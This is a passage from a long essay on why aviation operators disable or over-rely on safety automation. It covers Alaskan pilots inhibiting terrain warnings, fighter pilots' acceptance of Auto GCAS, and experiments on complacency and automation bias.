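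The chief pilot's other safeguard was that crews could inhibit the alerts only while they could see that they would clear the terrain. That test was sound when a crew switched the alerts off, but in the crashes that the NTSB had examined, the collision came later, after visibility had fallen. Crews also needed a rule about when to turn the alerts back on, and Hageland added one to its landing checklist only after three people had died.

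### Commercial pressure: Promech Air and Air Inter

Customers create some of these working conditions. On 25 June 2015 a de Havilland Otter belonging to Promech Air hit a mountainside near Ketchikan on a sightseeing flight, killing the pilot and eight passengers from a cruise ship. The former NTSB investigator Roger Cox writes in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that the airport was reporting rain and cloud at 800 feet, and that weather cameras showed the higher ridges were hidden. Investigators found that the inhibit switch had disabled the terrain warning system. AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* reports that the pilot had already flown two tours that day, while another carrier had cancelled its flights because of the weather.

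The NTSB's 2017 report attributed the accident to the pilot's decision to continue into cloud, a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in hazardous weather, and Promech's failure to manage the competitive pressure on Ketchikan's tour operators. A tour company that cancels may lose the day's income to one that flies, and passengers have to be back before their ship sails.

RTCA's minutes record that, in a simulated replay of the flight shown to the standards committee, the type of system on board produced 200 alerts, with about six and a half minutes of alerting in a flight of 10 to 15 minutes. The Promech pilot therefore had much the same reason as Hageland's pilots to press the switch, and also a commercial reason to fly. Conditions made the flight tempting, but at least one carrier cancelled despite working in the same market and weather.

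A company can also decide against a warning system for all its pilots. On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French domestic airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had instead selected a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system (GPWS). French rules did not then require one, and Air Inter had chosen not to fit it, mainly because the airline's fast approaches on short routes would have set off too many unwanted warnings.

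Air Inter's reasoning resembles that of the Alaskan pilots, but it matters who makes the decision. A Hageland pilot could easily switch the alerts back on when the weather worsened, whereas the Air Inter crew had no warning equipment to switch on. The airline was also better placed than any pilot to remove the conflict, since it could have slowed its approaches and fitted the equipment.

### The other crashes, and what they can prove

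The NTSB lists four earlier fatal collisions with terrain in Alaska in which pilots were flying with their alerts inhibited. With the Togiak crash they make five in about six years:

| Date | Place | Aircraft and operator | TAWS class |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Aleknagik | De Havilland Otter, GCI Communication | B |
| November 2013 | Saint Mary's | Cessna 208B, Hageland | B |
| June 2015 | Ketchikan | De Havilland Otter, Promech Air | B |
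| July 2015 | Juneau | Cessna 207A, SeaPort Airlines | C |
| October 2016 | Togiak | Cessna 208B, Hageland | B (probably inhibited) |

Class B is the version for aircraft with six to nine passenger seats. Class C is for smaller aircraft and alerts at lower clearances.

The list of crashes with inhibited alerts is weaker evidence than it seems that inhibiting them led to deaths. The NTSB's Shaun Williams told the standards committee that Alaskan operators had inhibited their alerts for 9,000 of 11,000 flight hours, or about 80% of the time, and according to RTCA's minutes, pilots often set the switch before take-off. At that rate, about 80% of crashes would happen with the alerts inhibited even if the alerts never saved anyone. Reconstructions of individual flights, such as the Togiak simulation with its 36 seconds of warning, are better evidence.

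The explanation from working conditions does not fit the Juneau crash well. The committee found no point earlier in that flight at which nuisance alerts would have sounded, and Ishihara thought the pilot had no need to inhibit the system. Conditions on that route did not force the choice, but the pilot may have carried over a habit from other routes or followed local custom. Williams made a similar observation about radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground directly below and can sound an alert at a height the pilot selects. He said that in every crash he had investigated, the pilot had typically set that height to zero.

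If working conditions start a practice and repetition keeps it going, one would expect it to become a habit. A pilot who needs to use the switch on most flights will find it simpler to use it on all of them.

### Pressure without orders

The NTSB's interviews with Hageland's staff produced no evidence of pressure to take unnecessary risks, though staff might have been expected to complain if conditions were pushing them towards risk. The board also found nothing to suggest that managers or schedules had influenced the captain's decision to continue. One pilot said that he fairly often ran into cloud unexpectedly, turned back each time, and always felt that the company supported him. The captain's colleagues had no concerns about his judgement, and his wife said that he had become more careful after friends died in crashes.

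The co-pilot's girlfriend said he had told her that flying at Hageland was like the "wild west", with flights in low visibility and below the legal minimums. No other pilot or FAA official whom investigators interviewed said anything similar. He had been at the company for less than three months, so he may have misread what he saw or noticed things his colleagues no longer did.

Older research points the other way. The NTSB's *Air Taxi Safety in Alaska* (1980) described a "bush syndrome" among operators, pilots and passengers, ranging from casual acceptance of Alaska's hazards to willingness to take unwarranted risks. It ranked this attitude among the main causes of the high accident rate, alongside poor airfields and poor weather information. The board's second study, *Aviation Safety in Alaska* (1995), put more weight on the demand for reliable air service in a place whose weather and facilities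 often couldn't support it. Pilots can feel that pressure without a manager bullying them, because everyone knows when a village is waiting for its mail.

Interviews with Alaska pilots support this milder account of pressure. For *Socializing the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2009), Paletz, Bearman and colleagues asked 28 pilots to describe an occasion when weather had tested their skill. The researchers did not ask about social pressure, but 16 of the pilots described some. They had followed the example of other pilots who were flying, agreed to a small request that led to a larger one, worried about how they would look to others, or grown used to conditions that once alarmed them.

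The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. Hageland's staff were asked about pressure from the company after a fatal crash, and they could truthfully deny it even if all the influences in the pilots' stories were present. Employees also have reasons to be guarded with accident investigators. The interview study collected accounts of memorable occasions from a small group, so it can't show how often such influences change a decision, or whether they did so over Togiak. The finding of no pressure probably holds for orders and threats, but it is little evidence about the influence of custom.

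Hageland's formal safety checks could easily have missed this custom. The company belonged to a voluntary programme run by the non-profit Medallion Foundation and earned its highest award about three months before the crash. Medallion's audits checked whether a company had the right policies on paper, not whether they worked. KYUK's *Report In On Hageland Crash Near Togiak* (2018) says that eight of ten Alaskan CFIT accidents over one period involved aircraft of companies with Medallion awards, but we can't tell whether that is a bad record without knowing how much of the state's flying those companies did. Hageland's training did no more to reveal the practice. Its flight simulator had no TAWS, so the instructor would announce, "Okay, your TAWS warning just went off."

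### Drift and normalization of deviance

Two theories try to explain how competent people can end up working without a safeguard when nobody decided they should. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen set out the first in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond one, the workload becomes intolerable beyond another, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff push it away from needless effort. Both pushes tend to move it towards the accident boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

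Rasmussen added that having several layers of protection makes this drift harder to notice, because when people remove one layer, the others still prevent an accident. On a clear day, a Hageland pilot who inhibited the alerts still had her most important protection, the view from the window. She got a quieter cockpit immediately and saw no ill effect, and her protection failed only when cloud blocked the view as well.

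The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986. Engineers had found hot gas damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more normal, until they accepted damage that would have shocked them at the start. In Vaughan's account, the engineers did not knowingly break rules, because they were following the standards their group had built up.

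That describes Hageland's chief pilot fairly well. She was defending a practice that the manufacturer's guide advised against but that was normal in Alaskan commercial flying, and she had thousands of uneventful hours to point to. But uneventful hours in clear air are almost no evidence of what happens when a pilot forgets the switch and meets cloud, which was the only dangerous combination.

Neither theory fits perfectly. Both describe gradual change, but nobody has published records showing that Alaskan pilots used the switch increasingly over the years. The conflict between 500 and 700 feet existed as soon as a low-flying operator installed the equipment, so many pilots may have started inhibiting it in the first week. Another difference is that damaged seals were a sign of danger, whereas a nuisance alert in clear air is a sign of a badly matched threshold. Drift is a more convincing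 explanation of what came next, when pilots went from silencing a bothersome alert to setting the switch before take-off.

### What has changed since

In 2017, the NTSB asked the FAA for terrain protection that works for single-engine commercial aircraft flying below the alerting threshold, without constant nuisance alerts (recommendation A-17-35). In 2018, it asked the FAA to work with operators on the risks of routinely inhibiting alerts and on procedures for restoring them (A-18-14), and to change the equipment standard so that alerts can't stay inhibited indefinitely (A-18-15).

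The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), the standard known as TSO-C151d, lowered the Class B threshold for cruising flight, the subject of A-17-35, from 700 feet to 500. It took effect on 31 August 2017 but covers only new applications for approval, so equipment already in aircraft did not have to change. According to Aviation Week, the FAA also allowed nine Alaskan carriers in 2020 to use Class C systems with a terrain display instead of Class B systems, because it judged that this would reduce nuisance alerts and keep the necessary level of safety.

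Lower height limits only partly reduce alerts, because the system looks to either side as well as ahead. An aircraft 500 feet above a valley floor still gets alerts from the valley walls. When the committee replayed the Promech flight with an older Class C system, the number of alerts fell only from 200 to 160. According to RTCA's minutes, members expected frequent alerts on that route even under the new Class C limit of 200 feet, though they thought Class C could help on more open routes like those near Togiak and Saint Mary's. The new Class B limit came from criteria for designing instrument procedures, not from Alaskan flying.

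Some members preferred a low-sensitivity mode, similar to the one helicopter systems already have, which would leave pilots with some protection. This mode would suit the problem better than a single lower threshold because pilots could quieten the system in a canyon without switching it off.

In response to A-18-14, the FAA issued a two-page notice in March 2023, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*. It explains the dangers of distraction and complacency and recommends that operators check whether their training covers the inhibit switch. The notice is not legally binding, and it leaves each company to decide when a pilot should turn the alerts back on, which was missing from Hageland's procedures.

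Progress on A-18-15 has been slower, although automatic restoration would directly address the problem of pilots forgetting to turn alerts back on. In 2019 the committee discussed a simple timer on the switch. One member objected that pilots would press it again every ten minutes. Pilots may well do that in a canyon with many nuisance alerts, but the objection doesn't apply to pilots who have forgotten that the alerts are off, because a returning alert would remind them.

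RTCA reactivated the committee in 2024 at the request of the FAA and its European counterpart. At the April meeting, the FAA's Richard Adler asked the committee to require that inhibited alerts come back on automatically, and warned that the agency would probably write the requirement into its own standard if the committee didn't, according to minutes from RTCA (2024). He added that restoring the alerts only at power-up wouldn't be enough, because in some accidents the pilot had inhibited them at the start of the flight that crashed. In June 2025 the committee presented a report scoping changes to the TAWS standard, according to RTCA (2025). That September, nine years after the Togiak crash, it went back to monitoring status without having produced the requirement Adler asked for. The terms of reference from RTCA (2025) listed no revised standard in preparation.

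## The view that professional culture decides: fighter pilots and automatic recovery

False alarms and flight conditions do not explain well why the pilot who crashed near Juneau in July 2015 had inhibited the terrain warnings. A third view attributes such decisions to professional culture. It holds that people whose standing depends on personal skill resist a device that takes control from them or implies that they are about to make a mistake, however well the device works.

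Fighter pilots should be the clearest case of professional culture deciding whether operators accept automation, because air forces select them for skill and confidence, and Auto GCAS takes control of the aircraft from them. Some of them opposed it for years, but most of those who now fly with it seem to accept it, and a good account of professional culture has to explain both.

### Pilots, surgeons and invulnerability

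The psychologists Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt collected the best-known evidence about such attitudes in *Culture at Work in Aviation and Medicine* (1998). They surveyed airline pilots in many countries, as well as surgeons and other hospital staff. Both groups took great pride in their work, and many members believed that ordinary human limits didn't apply to them. Most pilots and doctors agreed, for instance, that they made decisions as well in an emergency as on a normal day.

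The belief is stronger in some skilled trades than in others. In *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation*, Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000) compared more than 30,000 airline crew members with about 1,000 hospital staff. About 70% of senior surgeons said they could perform effectively at critical moments even when tired, but only 26% of pilots did. By then, airlines had spent about two decades training crews to admit their limits and speak up. The gap suggests that training can weaken the belief, though pilots and surgeons differ in many other ways.

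These questions were about fatigue and stress, so they don't show that a confident pilot will reject a machine. The cost rule for alarms helps to explain why he might, because wounded pride adds to the cost of a needless response. Suppose such a response costs $1,000 in fuel and delay, and giving way to the machine feels as bad to the pilot as losing another $100,000. If a crash would cost $100 million, he should still respond when more than about 1 alert in 1,000 is real.

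Pride would therefore have to be enormous to make ignoring a terrain warning worthwhile. Overconfidence is more dangerous because it lowers the pilot's estimate of the chance that the alert is real, potentially almost to zero. A pilot who is certain that he never loses track of the ground will treat every terrain warning as false.

Pilots also belong to cultures other than that of their profession, such as those of their country and airline. In 1997 Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt reported a survey of airline pilots in 12 countries. Attitudes to cockpit automation differed far more between countries than between airlines in the same country. If professional culture alone decided these attitudes, pilots in every country should have given similar answers.

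### The 2015 Black Hawk crash

On the night of 10 March 2015, a Black Hawk helicopter of the Louisiana Army National Guard crashed into Santa Rosa Sound, off Florida, during a training exercise, killing four Guardsmen and seven Marines. In their slides, *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), researchers at two US military laboratories, present the crash as one of two cases in which distrust of automation caused deaths. They write that the crew had set up an automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late. They ask why the crew were reluctant to use automation, but give no evidence of reluctance. They also date the crash to June, which is when the Guard published its findings.

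The Louisiana National Guard's *Black Hawk crash investigation findings released* (2015) attributes the crash instead to spatial disorientation, meaning that both pilots lost their sense of the aircraft's attitude and motion. Thick sea fog had rolled in, and they had failed to switch effectively from flying by sight to flying by instruments.

Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy orders were ignored and 11 men died* (2015) gives more detail from the full investigation report. The mission briefings required a cloud ceiling of at least 1,000 feet and at least three miles' visibility. One witness said that the lead pilot learned of ceilings below 200 feet less than an hour before take-off. About 15 seconds after the helicopter reached the water, he said he was pulling back to the east, but it was turning north. The helicopter climbed and fell rapidly, spun and flew backwards. He gave control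 to his co-pilot, who also showed signs of disorientation. The co-pilot suggested using the autopilot, but the helicopter was already outside the autopilot's operating limits.

This is weak evidence of distrust. The crew did turn to automation, and disorientation can explain why they did so late, because a pilot who thinks he is turning east doesn't yet know that he needs help. Unfamiliarity may also explain the delay. The lead pilot had more than 6,100 flight hours, but only about 82 of them were with night-vision goggles in this model of Black Hawk, and the co-pilot had 13. The investigators recommended better training records and refresher courses on weather briefings, disorientation and crew coordination, none of which concerned attitudes to automation.

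Culture does play a part in the investigators' account, through deference to the lead pilot. The soldier who assembled the team had wanted someone "aggressive at getting things done". Neither helicopter's crew challenged the lead pilot's decision to fly, probably because they respected him highly and were over-confident in his judgement. *Report pilots in Black Hawk crash disobeyed orders* (Military Times, 2015), an Associated Press account, attributes the overconfidence to the pilot himself, which is not quite what the investigators wrote. The crash is good evidence that admiration for a skilled pilot can keep people who know the rules from objecting, but it provides very little evidence about whether skilled pilots distrust machines.

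### Why a warning is not enough for a fighter pilot

Auto GCAS, the other case that Brill and colleagues present, supports the culture view much better. The system exists partly because pilots can become disoriented, as the Black Hawk crew did. The inner ear can't fully distinguish gravity from acceleration, so a pilot without a clear view or an instrument to check may feel a burst of speed as a climb. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* puts disorientation's share of fatal military flying accidents worldwide at 20% to 38%. Disorientation contributed to 101 deaths in one 21-year set of US Air Force data. Training has not solved the problem. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports no downward trend in the rate of accidents linked to disorientation over four decades.

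Fighter pilots can also lose consciousness in a hard turn, when the force drains blood from the brain. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond by pulling the wrong way.

Auto GCAS therefore performs the recovery itself. Like TAWS, it compares the projected flight path with stored terrain data. An inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's movement with on-board sensors, supplies the position. If a collision is imminent, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, which makes pilots feel five times their normal weight.

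### Thirty years from prototype to squadron

According to Niedober, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, engineers started work on the system in 1984 with an experimental F-16. The first version worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. It measured height above the ground with a radar altimeter, so, like the early GPWS, it was poor at detecting a mountain ahead. Engineers added the digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992, but for years the Air Force treated the system as support for other tests, not as a main subject of research.

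By 1996 the Air Force's money for the work had run out, and the team looked abroad for partners. Sweden joined, and in 1998 the team tested a version that worked across the aircraft's full range of flight. In May 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A business case prepared in 2005 and 2006 reported that the rate of CFIT accidents had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS. The Air Force fielded the system on the F-16 in 2014, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the first installations to 2013. Fielding on the F-35 began in 2019.

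Brill and colleagues write that the system met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", but again they don't document it. In interviews for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that some people in the Air Force had believed, and a few still believed, that "CFIT weeds out the weak". On that view, good pilots don't crash, so a system that prevents crashes protects only people who shouldn't be flying fighters. Combat equipment also tended to get money before safety equipment, so the system's advocates presented it as improving both combat capability and safety.

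Other accounts of the delay hardly mention pilots. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, attributes the delay to data storage, which was not good enough in the 1980s to put the system on operational aircraft. NLR says the savings from losing fewer aircraft finally convinced the Pentagon. Some older F-16s also had analog flight-control computers, and the Air Force Reserve Command describes work to add digital cards to these computers so that the aircraft could run Auto GCAS.

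Storage limits explain the delay in the early years better than resistance does, but they are a less convincing explanation for the years after 1998, when a full version had already flown. Money was short then, but an air force has to choose what to fund, and a belief that good pilots don't crash could easily influence that choice even if no pilot ever switched the system off. The record doesn't show how much of the delay came from that belief.

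### Ranked rules and the nuisance budget

The developers gave the system three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.
2. Do not impede: it must not interfere with the mission, so it must be free of nuisance activations.
3. Avoid collision.

The third rule, preventing crashes, is the system's purpose, but it ranks last. If it conflicts with the second rule, the system should hold back and risk a crash that it might have prevented, because the pilot may still have control of the situation. Designers who set a low alarm threshold for fear of missing a real danger make the opposite choice. The Auto GCAS developers accepted some misses and aimed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record.

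To apply the second rule, the researchers had to find out when a recovery comes too early. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so that the researchers could tell whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended and would not mistake a badly timed run for the pilot's real limit.

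Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground, but this team used time. For any approach to terrain there is a last moment, T, at which the hardest practical pull-up would still just clear the ground. The tests showed that pilots would accept a recovery that started at time t if:

T − 1.5 seconds ≤ t ≤ T

A recovery before that interval is a nuisance, and one after it is too late. The developers called the interval the nuisance budget.

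Time works better than height as a limit because the height an aircraft loses in a given time depends on how steeply it is diving. At 500 knots an aircraft covers about 1,270 feet in 1.5 seconds. Not counting the pull-up, it loses about 630 feet of height in that time in a 30-degree dive, but only about 110 feet in a 5-degree dive. A fixed height limit that was safe for the steep dive would interrupt the shallow one far too early. Alaskan pilots had that problem with the 700-foot threshold on their terrain warnings.

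The 1.5 seconds also limited how large the equipment's errors could be. Terrain maps, position sensors and predictions of how the aircraft will climb all contain errors, and the computer must start the recovery early enough to allow for them. If that took two seconds of margin, the system would have to start the recovery half a second too early for the pilots or risk letting the aircraft hit the ground.

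Pilots wanted the recovery to be aggressive as well as timely. A gentle climb would have to start much sooner, while the pilot still had plenty of choices. The system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls 5 G, which uses much of the F-16's ability and matches what fighter pilots learn to do themselves.

Before a recovery, two chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display (the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight data) and move towards each other as a collision approaches. They meet when the recovery begins, so a pilot who sees them closing can pull up first. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and they can cancel a recovery with a switch on the control stick.

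### What the test pilots accepted

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots, 14 men and one woman, who had all flown with the system. They interviewed the pilots, gave them an online questionnaire, watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences, meals and social events. Lyons, Ho and colleagues used the same interviews in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and concluded that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its reliability, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre also helped.

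Eleven of the pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph like Lee and See's. They tended to start with too little trust and finish just below the diagonal. They marked their initial trust from memory, so the improvement is less certain than it looks on the graph.

The pilots also chose the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS, on a ten-level scale. About 64% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and informs the human afterwards. Those with the least experience of the system chose the lowest levels. This counts against the view that skilled pilots object to losing control as such, since the pilots who had most often given up control to the system objected least. But pilots who disliked the system may also have avoided working on it.

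Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the system's engineers the same question. 80% chose level 7 for themselves, but only 46% guessed that pilots would choose it. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots, but that interpretation is too favorable because more than half of the engineers guessed wrong.

The pilots clearly had the self-image that the culture view describes. Nearly all of them mentioned a colleague who had died in a CFIT accident, yet some described Auto GCAS as a benefit to other pilots and not to themselves. Koltai and colleagues worry that this attitude could lead to disuse, but these pilots still accepted the system, perhaps because a system that never interferes has no drawback for a confident pilot.

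Pilots also said they would trust a new technology more readily if a fellow pilot presented it, rather than a manager or engineer. They described a divide between an older generation that flew by feel and a younger "Nintendo" generation that had grown up with automation. Some expected older pilots, including those in senior posts, to be the slowest to accept the system. Rumours circulated that it didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed by then carried it.

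All of this evidence comes from a small and unusual group of pilots. They had helped to develop or test the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them in its favour, and they had been trained to test their doubts about new equipment methodically. Squadron pilots get the system with the aircraft and have much less opportunity to test their doubts.

### What squadron pilots reported

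A survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, taken shortly after Auto GCAS entered service, partly fills that gap. Richardson (2017) used it to test the technology acceptance model, a standard theory that people use a new technology when they find it useful and easy to use. Richardson estimated the links between those two beliefs and the pilots' use of Auto GCAS, and concluded that the model was valid and useful for high-level automation in fighters. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019) is a later journal article on the same approach.

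The result is compatible with almost any view of culture, because professional pride could affect ratings of "perceived usefulness": a pilot who thinks he will never need rescuing will rate Auto GCAS as useless. The survey also recorded opinions at only one time, early in the system's service. Only about 12% of the pilots, or roughly 17 people, had reported an activation, and the rest were judging a system they had never felt take control.

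Interviews over a longer period suited the question better. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan to study how operational pilots' trust developed over four years. Ho and colleagues reported the first year's interviews in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). F-16 pilots generally received the system well, tended to blame its faults on hardware, and trusted it more as they heard of the lives it had saved. They also said an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

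That finding is hard for the culture view to explain. Auto GCAS activates only when a crash is seconds away, so an activation is much stronger evidence of a pilot's mistake than an early warning. If fighter pilots punished weakness as the saying about CFIT suggests, we would expect them to have looked down on anyone the system had rescued.

The reason a pilot needed rescuing may matter, though. On 5 May 2016, a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness during a training flight, and his F-16 automatically rolled upright and recovered. *Automation saves another pilot*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes his account of waking to his instructor's shouts and thinking at first that he was in bed. He later met engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system. Pilots can regard a blackout as a physical effect of strain, but they may be less forgiving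 of a colleague who failed to notice a hill. Interviews are also a poor way to find out what pilots say about each other in private.

### The worry about a combat tool

Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them could fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before.

Three of the 15 test pilots said that the system would change how pilots fly. Two of the three had long experience with it and had been able to watch others. One pilot said that he had flown lower "more comfortably" with it. These few remarks don't measure anyone's altitude, but they deserve more weight than guesses because they come from people who had seen the behaviour.

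Much of the argument was about the chevrons, which help a pilot recover before the system does but also show how much closer to the ground he can fly. Developmental test pilots, who test whether a system works, typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots, who judge how it will serve in missions, typically wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low each group flew. The concern that the chevrons might change how pilots flew also came up in the first-year interviews with squadron pilots.

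Professional culture could push pilots towards misuse of Auto GCAS, although the usual version of the view predicts disuse. Koltai and colleagues suggest that fighter pilots try to use every tool to their advantage, including in ways its designers didn't intend. The programme's advocates had also won support by presenting Auto GCAS as a combat improvement, so pilots would have had reason to treat it as one.

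### Lives saved and gaps in the protection

Brill and colleagues counted four confirmed saves by 2017, and the published total had passed ten pilots by the early 2020s. Not every activation is a save, because a conscious pilot might still have pulled up in the remaining second or so, but one who had blacked out would almost certainly have died.

Automatic recovery depends on good navigation data, and two F-16 crashes show how a pilot can lose such data. On 8 December 2020, a Wisconsin Air National Guard pilot died in a night crash in Michigan. He had been dealing with a loss of satellite navigation, and Air Force investigators concluded that he had become disoriented. On 6 May 2023, a pilot in South Korea ejected after a partial electrical failure disabled the main flight and navigation instruments in bad weather.

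Auto GCAS relies on data about the aircraft's position and motion. A fault in the navigation equipment can therefore disable the protection and confuse the pilot at the same time. A more trusting culture or a better nuisance budget would not help in that situation.

### Whether the culture changed

Between the first prototype and the squadrons' acceptance of the system, the equipment improved, a younger generation of pilots arrived, and the Secretary of Defense demanded fewer accidents. Later, the Air Force could also point to pilots the system had saved. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed to acceptance, because nobody measured fighter pilots' attitudes with the same questions in the 1980s and again after 2014.

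Still, the evidence favours the explanation that pilots accepted the system because it stopped giving them reasons to object. The test pilots who accepted it had the supreme confidence typical of their profession, and some still thought that only their colleagues needed it, so accepting it evidently didn't require them to see themselves differently. When they explained their trust, they talked mainly about false alarms, and they became more willing to hand over control as they gained experience with the system. Some of the early opposition may also have been sound judgement, since a pilot in 1984 had good reason to object to a system that could detect only the ground directly beneath him.

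Fighter pilots' idea of their job shaped what they would accept in an automatic recovery system, so much so that its designers ranked "do not impede" above "avoid collision". That idea probably also affected how long the Air Force took to pay for the system. But the case contradicts the stronger claim that a skilled trade will resist any device that takes control from its members.

One way to separate the two explanations would be to give today's pilots an equally reliable system that took control four seconds before the last possible moment. They should put up with the extra interruptions if the culture has become more welcoming to automatic protection, but many would switch the new system off if they accepted the current one because of its nuisance budget.

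## The view that reliable automation itself breeds over-reliance

Fighter pilots accepted Auto GCAS largely because it almost never interrupted them without cause. The fourth explanation is that this kind of reliability itself leads operators to rely on automation too much. When a system nearly always works, nearly every check finds nothing wrong, so an operator with other things to do checks less and less, and is not looking when the system does fail.

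This explanation concerns misuse, while the other three mostly concern disuse. Improving the equipment may make operators worse at catching the failures that remain. Bainbridge (1983) similarly argued that the more advanced an industrial plant's control system is, the more may depend on its operator, who has to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate and gets less practice at it.

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, thought that equipment of middling reliability might be the most dangerous, because it works often enough to seem dependable but still fails fairly often. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect failures and become good at handling them, while very reliable equipment seldom needs them to step in.

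### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is monitoring automation too little when it usually works. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on the machine's cue instead of searching for information oneself. It can lead to two errors, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't signal it. For example, a nurse might miss a failing patient because the monitor is quiet. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, a crew might shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

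Commission errors are harder to identify than the definition suggests. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 whose stall warning went off at about 150 knots during take-off from Denver in 1976. The warning was false. The instruments showed a normal airspeed and nose angle, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. They abandoned the take-off anyway, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. But the pilots had a split second to choose between a probable overrun and an aircraft that might not fly, and under the cost rule for alarms, obeying the warning may well have been the right choice.

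### What the monitoring experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known test of complacency in 1993. Forty people took part in two experiments, each completing four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. For some participants, the routine consistently caught either 14 of every 16 malfunctions or 9 of every 16. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

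People using an automated routine whose reliability varied caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people using one whose reliability stayed constant caught about 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions however reliable the routine was.

This is better evidence about predictability than about reliability. The two groups' routines were equally reliable on average, and a device that catches only 9 of 16 malfunctions isn't reliable by any ordinary standard. A follow-up by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, also from 1993, bears more directly on the fourth explanation. They varied the routine's reliability and found that people caught fewer of its failures as it became more reliable. The second experiment suggests that people neglect reliable automation when something else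 needs their attention, and not simply because they are lazy or bored.

Skitka had eighty students fly eight short simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press, and the other half had no aid. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

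| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students also obeyed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions on average, but they still did better overall than the unaided students. Their accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher when the aid was right and about 52 points lower when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it was right on fewer than about 80% of events. The comparison is rough, because on the six unannounced events Skitka counted any response as noticing, even pressing the wrong button.

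The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. On Lee and See's graph they would sit below the diagonal, where one expects disuse, yet they made the errors of people who trusted too much. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). Evidently, people can hand over a task to an aid without overrating it.

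In Skitka's next experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so they could not give monitoring their full attention. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference. Telling students about the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.8 of 6 under normal training to 2.6, but had no effect on omissions. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to be suspicious of. An omission error begins with no alert, so there is little to prompt a check, as Hageland's pilots found with their inhibit switch.

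### Why experts make the same errors

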